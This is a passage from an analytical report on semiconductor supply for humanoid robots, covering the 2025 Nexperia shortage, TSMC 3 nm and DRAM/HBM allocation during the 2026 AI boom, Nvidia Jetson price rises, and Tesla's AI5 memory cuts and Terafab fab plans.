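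This time the supply was cut off at packaging and testing, an inexpensive last step, rather than by a lack of fab capacity. Nexperia processes its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, but about 70% of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, China, that packages and tests the chips. S&P expected most car suppliers' stocks to last only until the end of October.

Honda was among the carmakers hit hardest. It halted a plant in Mexico that can make up to 200,000 vehicles a year and cut production in the United States and Canada. WardsAuto reports that the shortage lowered Honda's expected North American sales for the financial year by 110,000 vehicles. The missing parts were worth perhaps a few dollars per vehicle, but Honda put the lost profit at about ¥150 billion, which is roughly ¥1.4 million (around $9,000) for each lost sale.

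The shortage eased much sooner than the one in 2021. By mid-November, shipments from China had resumed and Honda expected to restart the Mexican plant within days, according to AP's *A crisis at chipmaker Nexperia sent automakers scrambling. Here's what to know*. But SemiMedia reports that two Honda plants in Japan stopped again for two days in January 2026 and then ran at reduced capacity for three. By March, production in Japan was 9% higher than a year earlier, and Youd (2026) describes it as still recovering from the shortage. Honda's loss of 110,000 vehicles is about 1% of what the whole industry lost in 2021, though it covers only one company.

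Politics probably explains part of the difference, since a government can lift an export restriction faster than anyone can build a fab. The type of chip also helped, because another maker's diode can usually replace Nexperia's, whereas a replacement microcontroller may need new software. Many large suppliers already had a second source for their most-used parts, and S&P Global (2025) notes that distributors' stocks gave them time to find and test alternatives. Honda was exposed because it relied on a single supplier for some components, as its executive vice president acknowledged, according to EVMagz.

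Nexperia's Chinese and European operations have been separating into distinct supply chains (Li, 2026, *One Nexperia, two supply chains?*). In November 2026 the Dutch company was still in court with its owner, Wingtech, seeking damages of $2 billion, according to the headline of Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

### Ways around a shortage

Robot makers are as vulnerable as carmakers to one missing part, since a humanoid is unusable if a knee doesn't work. But robot makers have more ways to cope with a shortage of joint-drive chips than of leading-edge processors.

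Stockpiling these chips is cheap. A factory making 100,000 robots a year could hold three months' supply of all the chips in Infineon's estimate of $500 per robot for $12.5 million. But it would have to buy them before a shortage. S&P found that panic buying made the 2021 shortage worse, and the same thing appears to be happening again, given the excess orders of 2026.

Robot makers can also design drives around parts that are easy to substitute, but this conflicts with the trend towards smaller drives. Six ordinary MOSFETs take up more room than one integrated chip, but several manufacturers make near-equivalents. A drive that combines the transistors, gate driver and sensors has fewer parts that could run short, but fewer companies supply them. A cramped finger joint may only have room for the integrated design. In a hip or knee, the bulkier design could be worth keeping as a backup.

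Switching to Chinese suppliers is a third way out of a shortage, and Nexperia's Chinese arm is the best example of how fast it can work. Cut off from European wafers, the company began looking for replacements in late 2025, introduced 300 mm wafers from Chinese manufacturers by the end of March 2026 and started early production runs in July and August. It says the larger wafers hold 2.2 to 2.5 times as many chips as 200 mm wafers, and it cut some prices while competitors were raising theirs. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* attributes this account to the head of the Chinese operation, who has good reason to make the recovery sound smooth, but even a rougher recovery would be much faster than building a fab.

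Chinese capacity is also limited. In August 2026 Infineon saw an opportunity in supply constraints among Chinese makers of car-grade chips, and the Chinese firm Yangjie was among the companies that raised power-chip prices, according to Chen (2026), in *Beyond GPUs*. Humanoid makers in China, which build most of the world's humanoids, can use local suppliers with little political risk. An American or European robot maker that bought from those suppliers would depend on exports that Beijing could stop at a few days' notice, as it did in October 2025.

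## Who got scarce chips in the shortage of 2026

AI data centres strained the supply of power chips in 2026, and strained the supply of leading-edge wafers and memory even more. AI companies got most of TSMC's 3 nm output and priority for new memory capacity. Phone makers could not get all the memory they wanted, and robot makers paid up to twice as much for the same computing modules.

### TSMC's 3 nm wafers

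In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected AI's share of TSMC's N3 output to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027, counting server processors and networking chips as well as accelerators. They thought N3 would have no spare capacity and that TSMC would run it above its rated capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by moving some production steps to other fabs.

TSMC does not publish N3 sales by customer, but the breakdown of its total revenue by product category provides a rough check. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, made up 66% of revenue in the second quarter, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, gives 68% for the third. The phone share fell from 22% to 21%. Total revenue grew 16% between the two quarters, however, so TSMC's revenue from phone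 chips rose about 10%, even though phone companies may be losing N3 capacity.

N3 capacity also seems to be larger than the earlier calculations assumed. Chiam and colleagues expected phones to use 437,000 wafers, which implied a total of about 1.1 million for 2026. But TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) put capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, or roughly 2 million a year. PC processors probably can't account for the difference, since they would have to use almost as many wafers as phones. If the higher figure is right, ten million robots a year would need 4% to 5% of N3's output instead of 8%, and a hundred million a little over 40% instead of 80%.

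TSMC can't quickly add more capacity because it lacks clean-room space for the machines. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* traces the problem to 2023 and 2024, when TSMC's capital spending fell even as the AI boom began. In January 2026 TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that fabs take so long to build that the year's spending would add almost no output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. He also admitted he was very nervous about whether AI demand was real. Most of a fab's costs are fixed, so TSMC would lose a lot of money if it built fabs and the orders didn't come. It would presumably be just as cautious about building fabs for robots that nobody had ordered yet.

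TSMC has since raised its planned spending for 2026, from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion in July. It normally stops expanding a node once capacity reaches the planned level, but it is now adding four 3 nm fabs. According to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the October earnings call, the first should start volume production in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027, followed by one in Arizona in the third quarter. A second Tainan fab and one in Japan should follow in 2028.

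That timetable fits Chiam and colleagues' view that TSMC would fall short of demand for about two years. In October Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large. 郑 reports that Wei couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept asking for more while TSMC expanded.

TSMC is also converting some 5 nm machines to make 3 nm chips. Nvidia's Thor is probably a 4 nm chip, and TSMC's 4 nm process is a variant of its 5 nm one. Robot makers might therefore gain less capacity than expected when accelerators move to newer nodes, because some of the machines will be converted too.

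Advanced packaging hasn't eased as much as Chiam and colleagues expected. They thought wafers had replaced CoWoS, TSMC's packaging technology, as the main bottleneck, since TSMC was planning its packaging capacity around the limited supply of N3 wafers. Customers could also turn to outside packaging firms or to EMIB, Intel's rival technology. But in July, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported that CoWoS was still tight and that orders were spilling over to other companies. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that CoWoS and both wafer processes were still tight. These reports don't show that packaging is the main limit again, because a packaging plant built to match scarce wafer supply would also stay full. Current robot modules don't use CoWoS in any case.

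### Which customers TSMC serves first

TSMC plans most of its capacity long before it makes the wafers. It says it takes more than five years to develop a new process and a product that uses it, prepare the capacity and reach high volume. During that time, TSMC learns its customers' product plans for several years ahead and talks to its customers' customers, such as cloud companies. It has also sent teams to American data centres to check progress on construction and power supplies. This system favours companies with large, predictable orders, which few robot makers have.

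Chiam and colleagues give several reasons why AI customers get priority over consumer electronics. AI chips are large and need complex packaging, so TSMC earns more on each one. AI has also produced most of TSMC's recent growth. The big AI labs have made multi-year computing commitments, whereas the phone market is saturated.

Wafer prices are rising too, but they don't limit robot makers' chip supply. TechNode's report forecast a 15% rise in 3 nm prices in the second half of 2026. If a wafer yields 115 robot processors and costs an assumed $20,000, the increase adds about $26 to the cost of each robot. A robot maker could afford a much larger increase.

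Most robot makers don't buy wafers. A company that uses Thor buys a module from Nvidia, and Nvidia decides how to divide its wafers between robot processors and other chips. In her September report, Chen found that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced manufacturing and packaging capacity. Robot makers therefore benefit from Nvidia's strong position at TSMC, but their supply depends on how much Nvidia values their business.

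Other phone chip designers are under more pressure than Apple. In July, Liu (2026) reported in *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs* that they were moving their best processors to 2 nm mainly to escape 3 nm, the most heavily booked process. AI chips are now straining 2 nm capacity as well. By September, Liu (2026), in *2nm capacity crunch may keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy*, expected these companies to keep spreading their products over several nodes, perhaps through 2027. A robot chip designer could do the same, but would have to pay for a separate design at each node and spread that cost over far fewer chips.

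### How many accelerators a phone wafer makes

Phones are still the largest users of N3 outside AI, so they are the most obvious source of extra wafers for accelerators. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a quarter of phones' N3 wafers would make about 0.7 million Rubins. That is 6.4 per wafer, well below the number the chip's size suggests.

Suppose Rubin, like Blackwell, has two processor dies of about 800 mm² each. About 64 such dies fit on a wafer. At the defect rates used earlier, 29 to 41 of them would work, enough for 14 to 20 Rubins.

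Chiam and colleagues don't explain the lower figure, but they note that a Rubin system contains many other 3 nm chips. These include the Vera processors, the switches that connect the accelerators and the chips that drive the optical links. If the estimate covers complete systems, some of the wafer area goes to these other chips. But we calculate that they would need 1.3 to 2.2 times as much wafer area as Rubin's own dies to account for the whole gap. That seems too much, since each Rubin needs only half a Vera and a share of the networking chips. Chiam and colleagues have probably also assumed a lower yield, which would be normal for such a large chip in its first year.

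The explanation changes how much AI computing each robot appears to displace. If only Rubin's own dies count, one Rubin uses as much N3 capacity as the processors for six to eight robots, not the 18 calculated earlier. Eighteen is the better figure for complete AI systems, since an accelerator is of little use without a processor and a network, but it would fall if Rubin's yield improved.

More wafers alone would not be enough, because Rubins also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). At 288 GB each, 0.7 million Rubins would need HBM equal to nearly 5% of the whole industry's expected use in 2026, which would leave even less DRAM for other buyers.

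### Why more HBM means less ordinary memory

HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, partly because the vertical connections through the stack take up some of each die's area, and partly because one bad die can ruin the whole stack.

By our calculation, a 10% rise in HBM output removes 10 to 14 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM from the market, about as much as a 10% fall in consumer device sales would free. HBM output will probably have to rise by much more than 10%, since Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra to have about four times as much HBM as its predecessor, Rubin.

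However, HBM was not always the most profitable use of a wafer in 2026. In March, Chiam and colleagues found that profit margins on ordinary DRAM had approached or passed those on HBM, because HBM makers had agreed on prices before the shortage became so severe.

Forecasts from late 2026 suggest that HBM may still earn less per unit of wafer area than the average for DRAM. 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026) reports a forecast that DRAM sales will rise 69% to $1.15 trillion in 2027, which implies about $680 billion in 2026. Dividing the 2026 figure by Chiam and colleagues' estimate of demand gives an average price of about $1.70 per gigabit, or $2.60 if a third of the demand went unmet. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives a range of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit for HBM4 in 2027. The top of that range is about three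 times the $1.70 average, but HBM uses nearly four times the wafer area per gigabit.

Slower growth in HBM might not leave more memory for robots, since DRAM makers could sell the extra capacity to server companies. They kept moving capacity from phones to servers in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026). Phone makers' memory allocations were still tight even though they were building fewer phones.

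### Robots and servers in the same queue

Robots and data centres now compete directly for LPDDR. AI companies want it because it uses less power than ordinary server memory, so they can run more servers on the same electricity supply. 박 reports that Samsung has developed an LPDDR5X server module called SOCAMM2, and that SK hynix is mass-producing a 192 GB version for Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems.

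Each Vera processor uses 1,536 GB, which eight of the SK hynix modules would supply. A rack with 72 Rubins has 36 Veras, so it needs about 55,000 GB, as much as 432 of Nvidia's top robot modules. By Counterpoint's estimate of demand, all the humanoids made in 2026 need about as much DRAM as 19 such racks.

The companies buying these racks can also spend far more than robot makers. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that memory, including flash, would take up 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, and that their total capital spending would rise 50% in 2027. These forecasts imply that memory spending would more than double while spending on everything else fell by about 9%. That seems unlikely during an AI building boom, and TrendForce has since lowered its forecasts of memory sales in 2027. But even the 47% estimate for 2026 shows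 how much the cloud companies are willing to pay for memory.

Many cloud companies have long-term agreements with the memory makers that secure a volume of memory and, in some cases, limit the price. 蘇 reports that agreed price ranges kept some sellers' server DRAM price increases below the market average in the fourth quarter. Makers of cars, phones and robots are now asking for similar agreements, according to 박, but the memory makers are concentrating on server products because those earn them more.

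Each new agreement leaves less for buyers without one. In September, Han expected the imbalance to get worse in 2027 as manufacturers signed more agreements (*Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, 2026). A month later, industry sources told Han that supply from the leading manufacturers would shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters (*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, 2026). That presumably refers to the supply left for the open market, since such a large cut in total production would be hard to reconcile with the forecast growth in sales.

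DRAM prices should rise more slowly in 2027. TrendForce expects increases of 5% to 10% in the first quarter, 3% to 8% in the second and no more than 5% in each of the last two. We calculate that these increases would leave DRAM 8% to 31% more expensive at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects contract prices to start falling in early 2028, as supply grows and server shipments slow. SK hynix instead forecasts a shortage through 2030, though it has an interest in persuading customers to sign long agreements now. Flash storage is likely to become cheaper sooner, as TrendForce already sees a surplus and expects prices to fall from the second quarter of 2027.

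### What robot makers paid

Nvidia raised the prices of its Jetson modules in July 2026 without giving a reason. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%* lists the old and new prices, some of which appear below. The module prices apply to orders of at least a thousand. We divided each increase by the module's memory to get the last column.

| Module | Memory | Old price | New price | Increase | Increase per GB |
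|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5000 | 128 GB | $2,999 | $4,999 | 67% | $16 |
| T4000 | 64 GB | $1,999 | $2,999 | 50% | $16 |
| AGX Orin | 64 GB | $1,599 | $2,999 | 88% | $22 |
| AGX Orin | 32 GB | $899 | $1,799 | 100% | $28 |
| Orin NX | 16 GB | $599 | $999 | 67% | $25 |
| Orin Nano | 8 GB | $299 | $399 | 33% | $13 |

Industry observers blamed the cost of memory for the price increases. The increases for the two Thor modules fit that explanation, since they were exactly the same per gigabyte. But memory costs may not explain everything, because several of the increases are larger than the full price of the memory at the estimated 2026 DRAM average of $14 to $21 per gigabyte given above. Nvidia must either be paying more than the average or have widened its profit margin.

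A robot maker that chooses the older Orin processor avoids the shortage at TSMC but not the shortage of memory, and the price of the 32 GB AGX Orin doubled. Nvidia also raised the prices of the even older TX2 and Xavier modules, which it was discontinuing.

Robot makers can save money by using less memory. Choosing a T4000 over a T5000 saved $1,000 before July and saves $2,000 now. The 32 GB and 16 GB Thor modules due in early 2027 should offer further savings, though Nvidia hasn't announced their prices. ServeTheHome reports that Nvidia is also releasing software tools to reduce memory use, with the stated aim of letting customers move to a smaller version of the same hardware. Nvidia named several robotics customers that had already done this with Orin, and another that used the memory it saved on a TX2 to add features. Tesla also adapted to the shortage by cutting the memory planned for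 its own robot chips.

Some developers are using or considering alternatives to Nvidia. In *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*, a discussion among users of the popular robot software ROS, one participant said their team had moved simpler vision tasks to small PCs with Intel graphics. Others recommended Chinese processors from Rockchip, Allwinner and D-Robotics. A board with Rockchip's RK3588 and 8 GB of memory was available from about $200.

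Switching is harder for robots that run large AI models. Much of their software uses CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and would have to be rewritten for another company's chips. One developer said Rockchip boards worked if the robot did very little AI processing on board, but that the immature software tools caused trouble later. The same developer thought a price rise was easy to absorb for one robot but much harder for two hundred. The discussion involved only a small sample of developers, many of them hobbyists or researchers, so it can't show how many companies have switched.

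Little public evidence shows how individual Chinese humanoid makers coped. A domestic processor would let them avoid Nvidia's prices, but they would still have to buy DRAM in a tight market. The shortage didn't stop production across the industry. Counterpoint counted over 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter, after Nvidia's price rise, up from an average of about 11,000 a quarter in the first half. Manufacturers may have relied on stocks of older parts, used less memory or accepted lower profits.

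If memory stays scarce, small robot companies could face the same problems as small phone and laptop makers. Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built* reports that memory now makes up 60% of material costs at Fairphone, a small Dutch phone maker. Other small manufacturers are redesigning their products and having to test for fake chips.

For now, robot makers buy too little to influence the prices they pay. Counterpoint estimates that humanoids need about 0.002% of the world's DRAM in 2026. Memory makers could easily supply that much, so robot makers struggle because they are low-priority customers. That could change, since Hsiao reports that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron are already developing products for robots.

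Some robot makers could also afford to pay more. The extra $2,000 for a T5000 is 2% of the price of a $100,000 humanoid, although it would be 20% of the price of a $10,000 one. If robots did enough valuable work, their makers could probably outbid phone companies for memory and sign the same kind of long-term agreements as cloud companies. We can't learn from the shortage of 2026 whether they could also outbid AI companies, because most humanoids still went to research, data collection and entertainment, so no robot maker had large profits from robot labour.

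## Tesla's chips for Optimus and its plan to build a fab

Tesla plans to use the same processor, AI5, in its Optimus humanoid and in the data-centre clusters that train its AI models. Most robot makers compete for chips only with other companies, but Tesla will also have to divide its own AI5s between robots and training. In response to the 2026 memory shortage, Tesla plans to use less memory per chip. Tesla and SpaceX, the rocket and AI company that Elon Musk also runs, plan to build a fab called Terafab.

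### Less memory in each robot

Musk said on 1 October 2026 that Tesla would cut the memory planned for AI5 and its successor, AI6, to secure enough for Optimus, according to IT之家's *马斯克：为推进Optimus机器人量产，特斯拉AI5芯片内存用量砍半* (2026). He was replying to an X user's calculation based on Micron's new forecast that each humanoid would need more than 200 GB of DRAM. The user pointed out that 10 billion such robots would need 2 trillion GB, or 44 years of world output at about 45 billion GB a year.

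He partly reversed the AI5 cut a day later. cnBeta's *马斯克先将特斯拉AI5芯片内存砍半 随后又上调至96GB* (2026) reports that he explained Tesla would otherwise have been the only customer for the lowest-density version of LPDDR5. In November he also announced a cut to AI4.5, a chip for cars.

| Chip | Main use | Original plan | First cut | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI5 | Optimus and training | 144 GB | 72 GB, 1 October | 96 GB, 2 October |
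| AI6 | Optimus and data centres | 216 GB | 144 GB, 1 October | 144 GB |
| AI4.5 | Cars | 32 GB | 24 GB, late November | Reportedly cancelled |

AI5 has several separate memory packages around it, so Tesla can reduce total memory by using smaller packages instead of fewer, which keeps the number of data lines and the bandwidth the same. For example, twelve packages would provide 144 GB at 12 GB each, 96 GB at 8 GB each or 72 GB at 6 GB each. Tesla hasn't published the actual layout, but one like this would explain why 72 GB required an unusual part. A part with only one buyer is risky because its maker has little reason to keep producing it, and the buyer can't buy from distributors' stocks in a shortage.

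We calculate that cutting AI5's memory from 144 to 96 GB saves about $670 to $1,000 per robot at the average DRAM price estimated earlier, $14 to $21 per GB. It also lets the same amount of memory supply 50% more robots. But even with 144 GB each, a million robots a year would need only 0.3% of world DRAM demand in 2026, so Tesla was probably worried about price and its place in the memory makers' queue.

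Musk expects the cuts to have a negligible effect on Optimus because bandwidth is more likely than capacity to limit its performance. The laboratory measurements make this plausible for current models, which need far less than 96 GB. The cut would matter more for the larger models that some researchers expect general-purpose robots to need. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters would have fitted in 144 GB but won't fit in 96 GB, so Tesla would have to use fewer bits per parameter.

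No independent test has yet confirmed the claim about Optimus or Musk's claims about AI5's speed, and cnBeta notes that even the memory figures come from his posts rather than a Tesla specification. He has compared a single AI5 to Nvidia's Hopper accelerators and a pair to Blackwell, and has claimed three times the performance per watt of Nvidia's products at about a tenth of the cost. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4's Raw Computing Power* (2026) gives his estimate of ten times the raw computing power of AI4, Tesla's current car chip, and up to 50 times the overall performance if Tesla designs the chip and software together. The 50-fold figure depends on software and varies by task, so it is of little use in estimating how many chips Tesla will need.

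### The car chip that ran short of bandwidth

AI4 uses GDDR6, a fast type of memory designed for graphics cards. IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4足以实现“超人驾驶”，AI5优先留给Optimus机器人* (2026) says the car computer has about 32 GB in total, shared between two processors. In November, Musk said the cost of AI4 had doubled because of memory and storage prices, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla's AI4 computer now costs twice as much* (2026).

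AI4.5 was meant to be a modest upgrade to AI4, with about twice the memory and 10% more computing power and bandwidth. Tesla switched it to LPDDR5X to save energy, and Musk then cut the planned memory from 32 to 24 GB per chip, still 50% more than AI4's 16 GB. He said it was "hard to use 32GB anyway, given memory bandwidth constraints" (Faisal, 2026, *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites*).

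About ten days later, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported that Musk had abandoned the chip, citing two people familiar with the matter. According to Faisal's account of that report, AI4.5 couldn't move data fast enough with its new memory. Tesla had not confirmed the cancellation by early December.

If the report is right, it supports Musk's view that bandwidth can matter more than capacity, but it also shows how a chip designer can misjudge bandwidth when changing memory types. AI5 also uses low-power memory. Musk has said that the cuts did not affect its bandwidth, but that doesn't establish that the bandwidth was sufficient before them.

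### Dividing AI5 between robots, training and cars

Tesla originally intended AI5 for both cars and robots. *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Musk wrote in January 2026 that the chip would "make the cars almost perfect and greatly enhance Optimus". By April he was saying that AI4 was good enough for self-driving, so AI5 would go first to Optimus and Tesla's training clusters. He repeated this on 22 November, when a Tesla owner asked whether to wait for the new chip.

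At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, Elon Musk said cars would gradually switch to AI5 in a few years, partly because AI4 uses an older manufacturing process. IT之家's *马斯克：特斯拉AI4芯片潜力还没榨干，AI5先给Optimus人形机器人用* (2026) reports that AI5 will still go to Optimus first.

Without AI4.5, cars could be competing for AI5 again sooner. Faisal reports that Tesla is considering simpler, lower-power versions of AI5 and AI6 for cars, because the current designs use enough electricity to reduce driving range. Power use is an even bigger problem in a humanoid, which has a far smaller battery.

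Musk has given an order of priority but no numbers for the split between robots and training. The training share could be large. Tesla expects to have 400 MW of training infrastructure by the end of 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026). This presumably runs mostly on other chips, because AI5 isn't in volume production yet. If Tesla built another cluster of the same size from AI5s, it would need roughly a million of them, as many as a million robots with one each. This assumes that each chip uses 200 W and that networking, cooling and other equipment use as much power again. Each chip in the cluster would also need the same LPDDR5 as a chip in a robot.

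Tesla may eventually stop using AI5 for training. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap* describes a separate training processor, D3, with several dies and stacked HBM. (The roadmap also renames AI5 and AI6 as SI5 and SI6.) If D3 replaced AI5 in training clusters, robots and training would no longer compete for the same chip, but they would still compete for DRAM production.

### The production schedule

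The table gives the dates that Musk and Tesla announced in the last months of 2026.

| Milestone | Target |
|---|---|
| Volume production of AI5 | April 2027, later given as the second quarter |
| First working Terafab test chip | May or June 2027 |
| Large-scale production of Optimus | About the fourth quarter of 2027 |
| First Optimus deliveries outside Tesla | About the end of 2027 |
| Up to 20,000 Optimus robots a week | End of 2027 |
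| Volume production at Terafab | Third quarter of 2028, later given as late 2028 |

Tesla began making Optimus on its large production line in Fremont, California, in October 2026. The line's eventual target is a million robots a year. Making 20,000 a week would slightly exceed that rate, and would be about five times the 200,000 humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière assume the whole world will be making at the end of 2027.

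Chips would probably not stop Tesla from reaching that rate. If AI5 has a die of about 400 mm², as assumed earlier for robot processors, 20,000 robots a week would need about 175 wafers a week. Reducers look like a much bigger obstacle, since current world output is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that when asked about the supply of precision gears, Musk said Tesla was inventing new ways to make them, but named no suppliers.

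TSMC in Arizona and Samsung in Texas are due to make Tesla's AI5 chip, both using 2 nm-class processes, according to cnBeta. That looks early for TSMC in Arizona, where its new 3 nm fab isn't due to start volume production until the third quarter of 2027. Either the Arizona chips will use an older process or most of the first AI5s will come from elsewhere, perhaps Samsung. If Samsung makes a large share, AI5 will compete less with accelerators for TSMC's wafers, but just as much for memory.

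### One terawatt of chips a year

Musk announced Terafab in March 2026 with a goal of making one terawatt (1,000 GW) of computing hardware a year. That figure is the power the chips would draw, so it doesn't directly measure how many calculations they could do. About 100 to 200 GW would be used on Earth and the rest in data centres in space.

The terrestrial figure matches a simple calculation for robots:

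1 billion robots a year × 100 to 200 W each = 100 to 200 GW a year

The arithmetic is correct, and the power per robot is reasonable, since it is close to the maximum for the T5000 and for Figure 02's GPUs. The number of robots is much less realistic in the near term. Fremont's target of a million robots a year would need only 0.1 to 0.2 GW of chips, a thousandth of the terrestrial goal. Cars and data centres on Earth could use some of the rest, but the goal as a whole is mainly to supply AI in space.

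By the earlier estimate, the processors for a billion robots a year would need about 18 fabs that each process 40,000 wafers a month. If the space chips used as much power per wafer as the robot chips, the full terawatt would need five to ten times as many wafers, or 90 to 180 such fabs. Chips designed to run hotter would reduce that number, because the goal is set in watts. The estimate leaves out memory, which Terafab is also supposed to make.

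### The first phase

SpaceX and Tesla published more detailed plans in August 2026. The Tom's Hardware article *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape* describes a site on SpaceX land in Grimes County, Texas, with an initial investment of $16.8 billion. The finished campus would have more than 100 million square feet of manufacturing space and make processors for Optimus, Tesla's driverless Cybercab and data centres in space.

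Terafab would make, package and test processors and memory on one campus instead of in separate plants. The companies expect this to shorten the production cycle. The first phase is expected to make its processors with 14A, an upcoming Intel process.

Tesla is first building a smaller research fab at its Austin car plant. Construction began in April 2026, and Tesla plans to start setting up the equipment in the first half of 2027. 东方财富网's *马斯克：SpaceX与特斯拉的Terafab项目计划2028年实现芯片量产* (2026) reports that the first test chip will contain SRAM, a fast type of memory usually built into processors. SRAM repeats the same small circuit many times, which makes it easier for engineers to find manufacturing defects. A working test chip would be progress, but would not show that a fab could make large processors at a good yield.

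Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026) reports that in October Musk aimed for volume production by the third quarter of 2028, with "big error bars" on the date. He also called the schedule "very aggressive". By the December shareholder meeting, the target was late 2028.

### Cost, tools and experience

Terafab's first phase, at $16.8 billion, is small compared with the goal. TSMC plans to spend about four times as much, $60–64 billion, in 2026 alone. Even if $16.8 billion paid for a complete fab with a capacity of 40,000 wafers a month, 90 to 180 such fabs would cost $1.5 to $3 trillion.

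SpaceX already has other expensive plans. By August, *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a sceptical investment newsletter, had put the total for the company's plans at $430 billion. It estimates that SpaceX's target of 13 GW of computing by the end of 2027 will cost at least $225 billion in that year. At the same cost per gigawatt, building a terawatt of data centres a year would cost about $17 trillion, before any extra cost of launching them. Robot computers would be cheaper because they don't need buildings or power plants, but most of Terafab's planned output is for data centres, so someone would have to pay for far more than the fab.

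Even with enough money, Terafab couldn't get its equipment immediately either. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used at leading-edge nodes, and Terafab would have to queue for them with TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Demand for other chipmaking tools is also high. In December 2026, EconoTimes reported that worldwide equipment sales had risen 45% to a record $48.84 billion, apparently for a single quarter.

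Inexperience may be harder to overcome. TSMC says it takes more than five years to develop a process and a product that uses it and bring them to high volume. Using Intel's 14A would save Terafab from inventing its own process, but its engineers would still have to learn to run hundreds of steps with few defects. 14A also wouldn't give Terafab a way to make DRAM. Volume production in late 2028 would come a little over two years after the August announcement. Infineon, with decades of experience, took three years from the start of construction to open its Dresden fab.

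### Whether outside suppliers could keep up

Musk's main argument for Terafab is that existing suppliers can't provide enough chips to scale up Optimus. TSMC's caution about expanding for AI customers gives this argument some support, since a chip company has even less reason to add capacity for robots that don't exist yet. Tesla can take the risk of building that capacity because it would also profit from selling the robots.

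The argument is much weaker for the first few million robots. A million processors a year would need only about 0.4% of TSMC's 3 nm capacity, by the higher estimate, and Tesla also has a $16.5 billion manufacturing agreement with Samsung. Outside suppliers could plausibly make enough chips for Optimus until output reached tens of millions of robots a year, which on most forecasts is well into the 2030s. Even then, Tesla could pay a supplier in advance to build a fab, as Infineon's data-centre customers have begun to do for power chips.

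Memory is a better reason for Tesla to want its own production, since the company has already had to reduce the memory in its designs. But DRAM is the part of the plan for which Tesla and SpaceX can't simply use Intel's process.

Tesla seems to be preparing for delays. Faisal, again citing The Information, reports that Tesla is talking to Intel about making its AI chips on 14A if Terafab falls behind. That would protect Tesla against construction or staffing problems, but it would not help much if 14A itself were late, because Terafab's first phase is expected to use the same process.

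### Tesla's dates and robots that build fabs

There is good reason to doubt Musk's schedules. In January 2026, he expected Europe and China to approve Tesla's driver-assistance software in February. 每经网's *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (2026) reports that in December he was still hoping for both approvals by the end of the month. Regulators control those dates, so they are weak evidence about Tesla's engineering. The changes to its chip plans are more relevant. In July, Musk said AI4.5 would enter production around the middle of 2027, but by December Tesla had reportedly cancelled it. Terafab's target also moved from the third quarter of 2028 to late 2028 within about six weeks, before equipment setup had begun at the research fab.

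Tesla plans for Optimus robots to help build Terafab, which would be an early example of robots expanding the supply of chips for more robots. But on Tesla's schedule, useful robots won't be available at scale until about a year before Terafab begins volume production. By then, much of the first building would have to be finished and its equipment on order, so the robots could help more with later phases.

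A delay to Optimus would have little effect on Terafab's first phase if human workers could build it without robots. The first robots wouldn't have to wait for Terafab either, because TSMC and Samsung make AI5. The robots and the fab would start to depend on each other only if Optimus became good at construction work and Tesla then made more robots than outside suppliers could provide chips for.

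## How many chips the robots that build and run fabs would need

If Optimus robots help build Terafab, as Tesla hopes, they will need very few of the world's chips. Intel plans to employ about 10,000 people to build and run two leading-edge fabs in Ohio. By this reference's calculation, the main processors for 10,000 robots would fit on about 87 wafers, which a fab making 50,000 wafers a month produces in under two hours. Robots would need a large number of chips only if they also took over much of the world's other industrial work, or if they relied very heavily on data centres.

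### The people who build and run a fab

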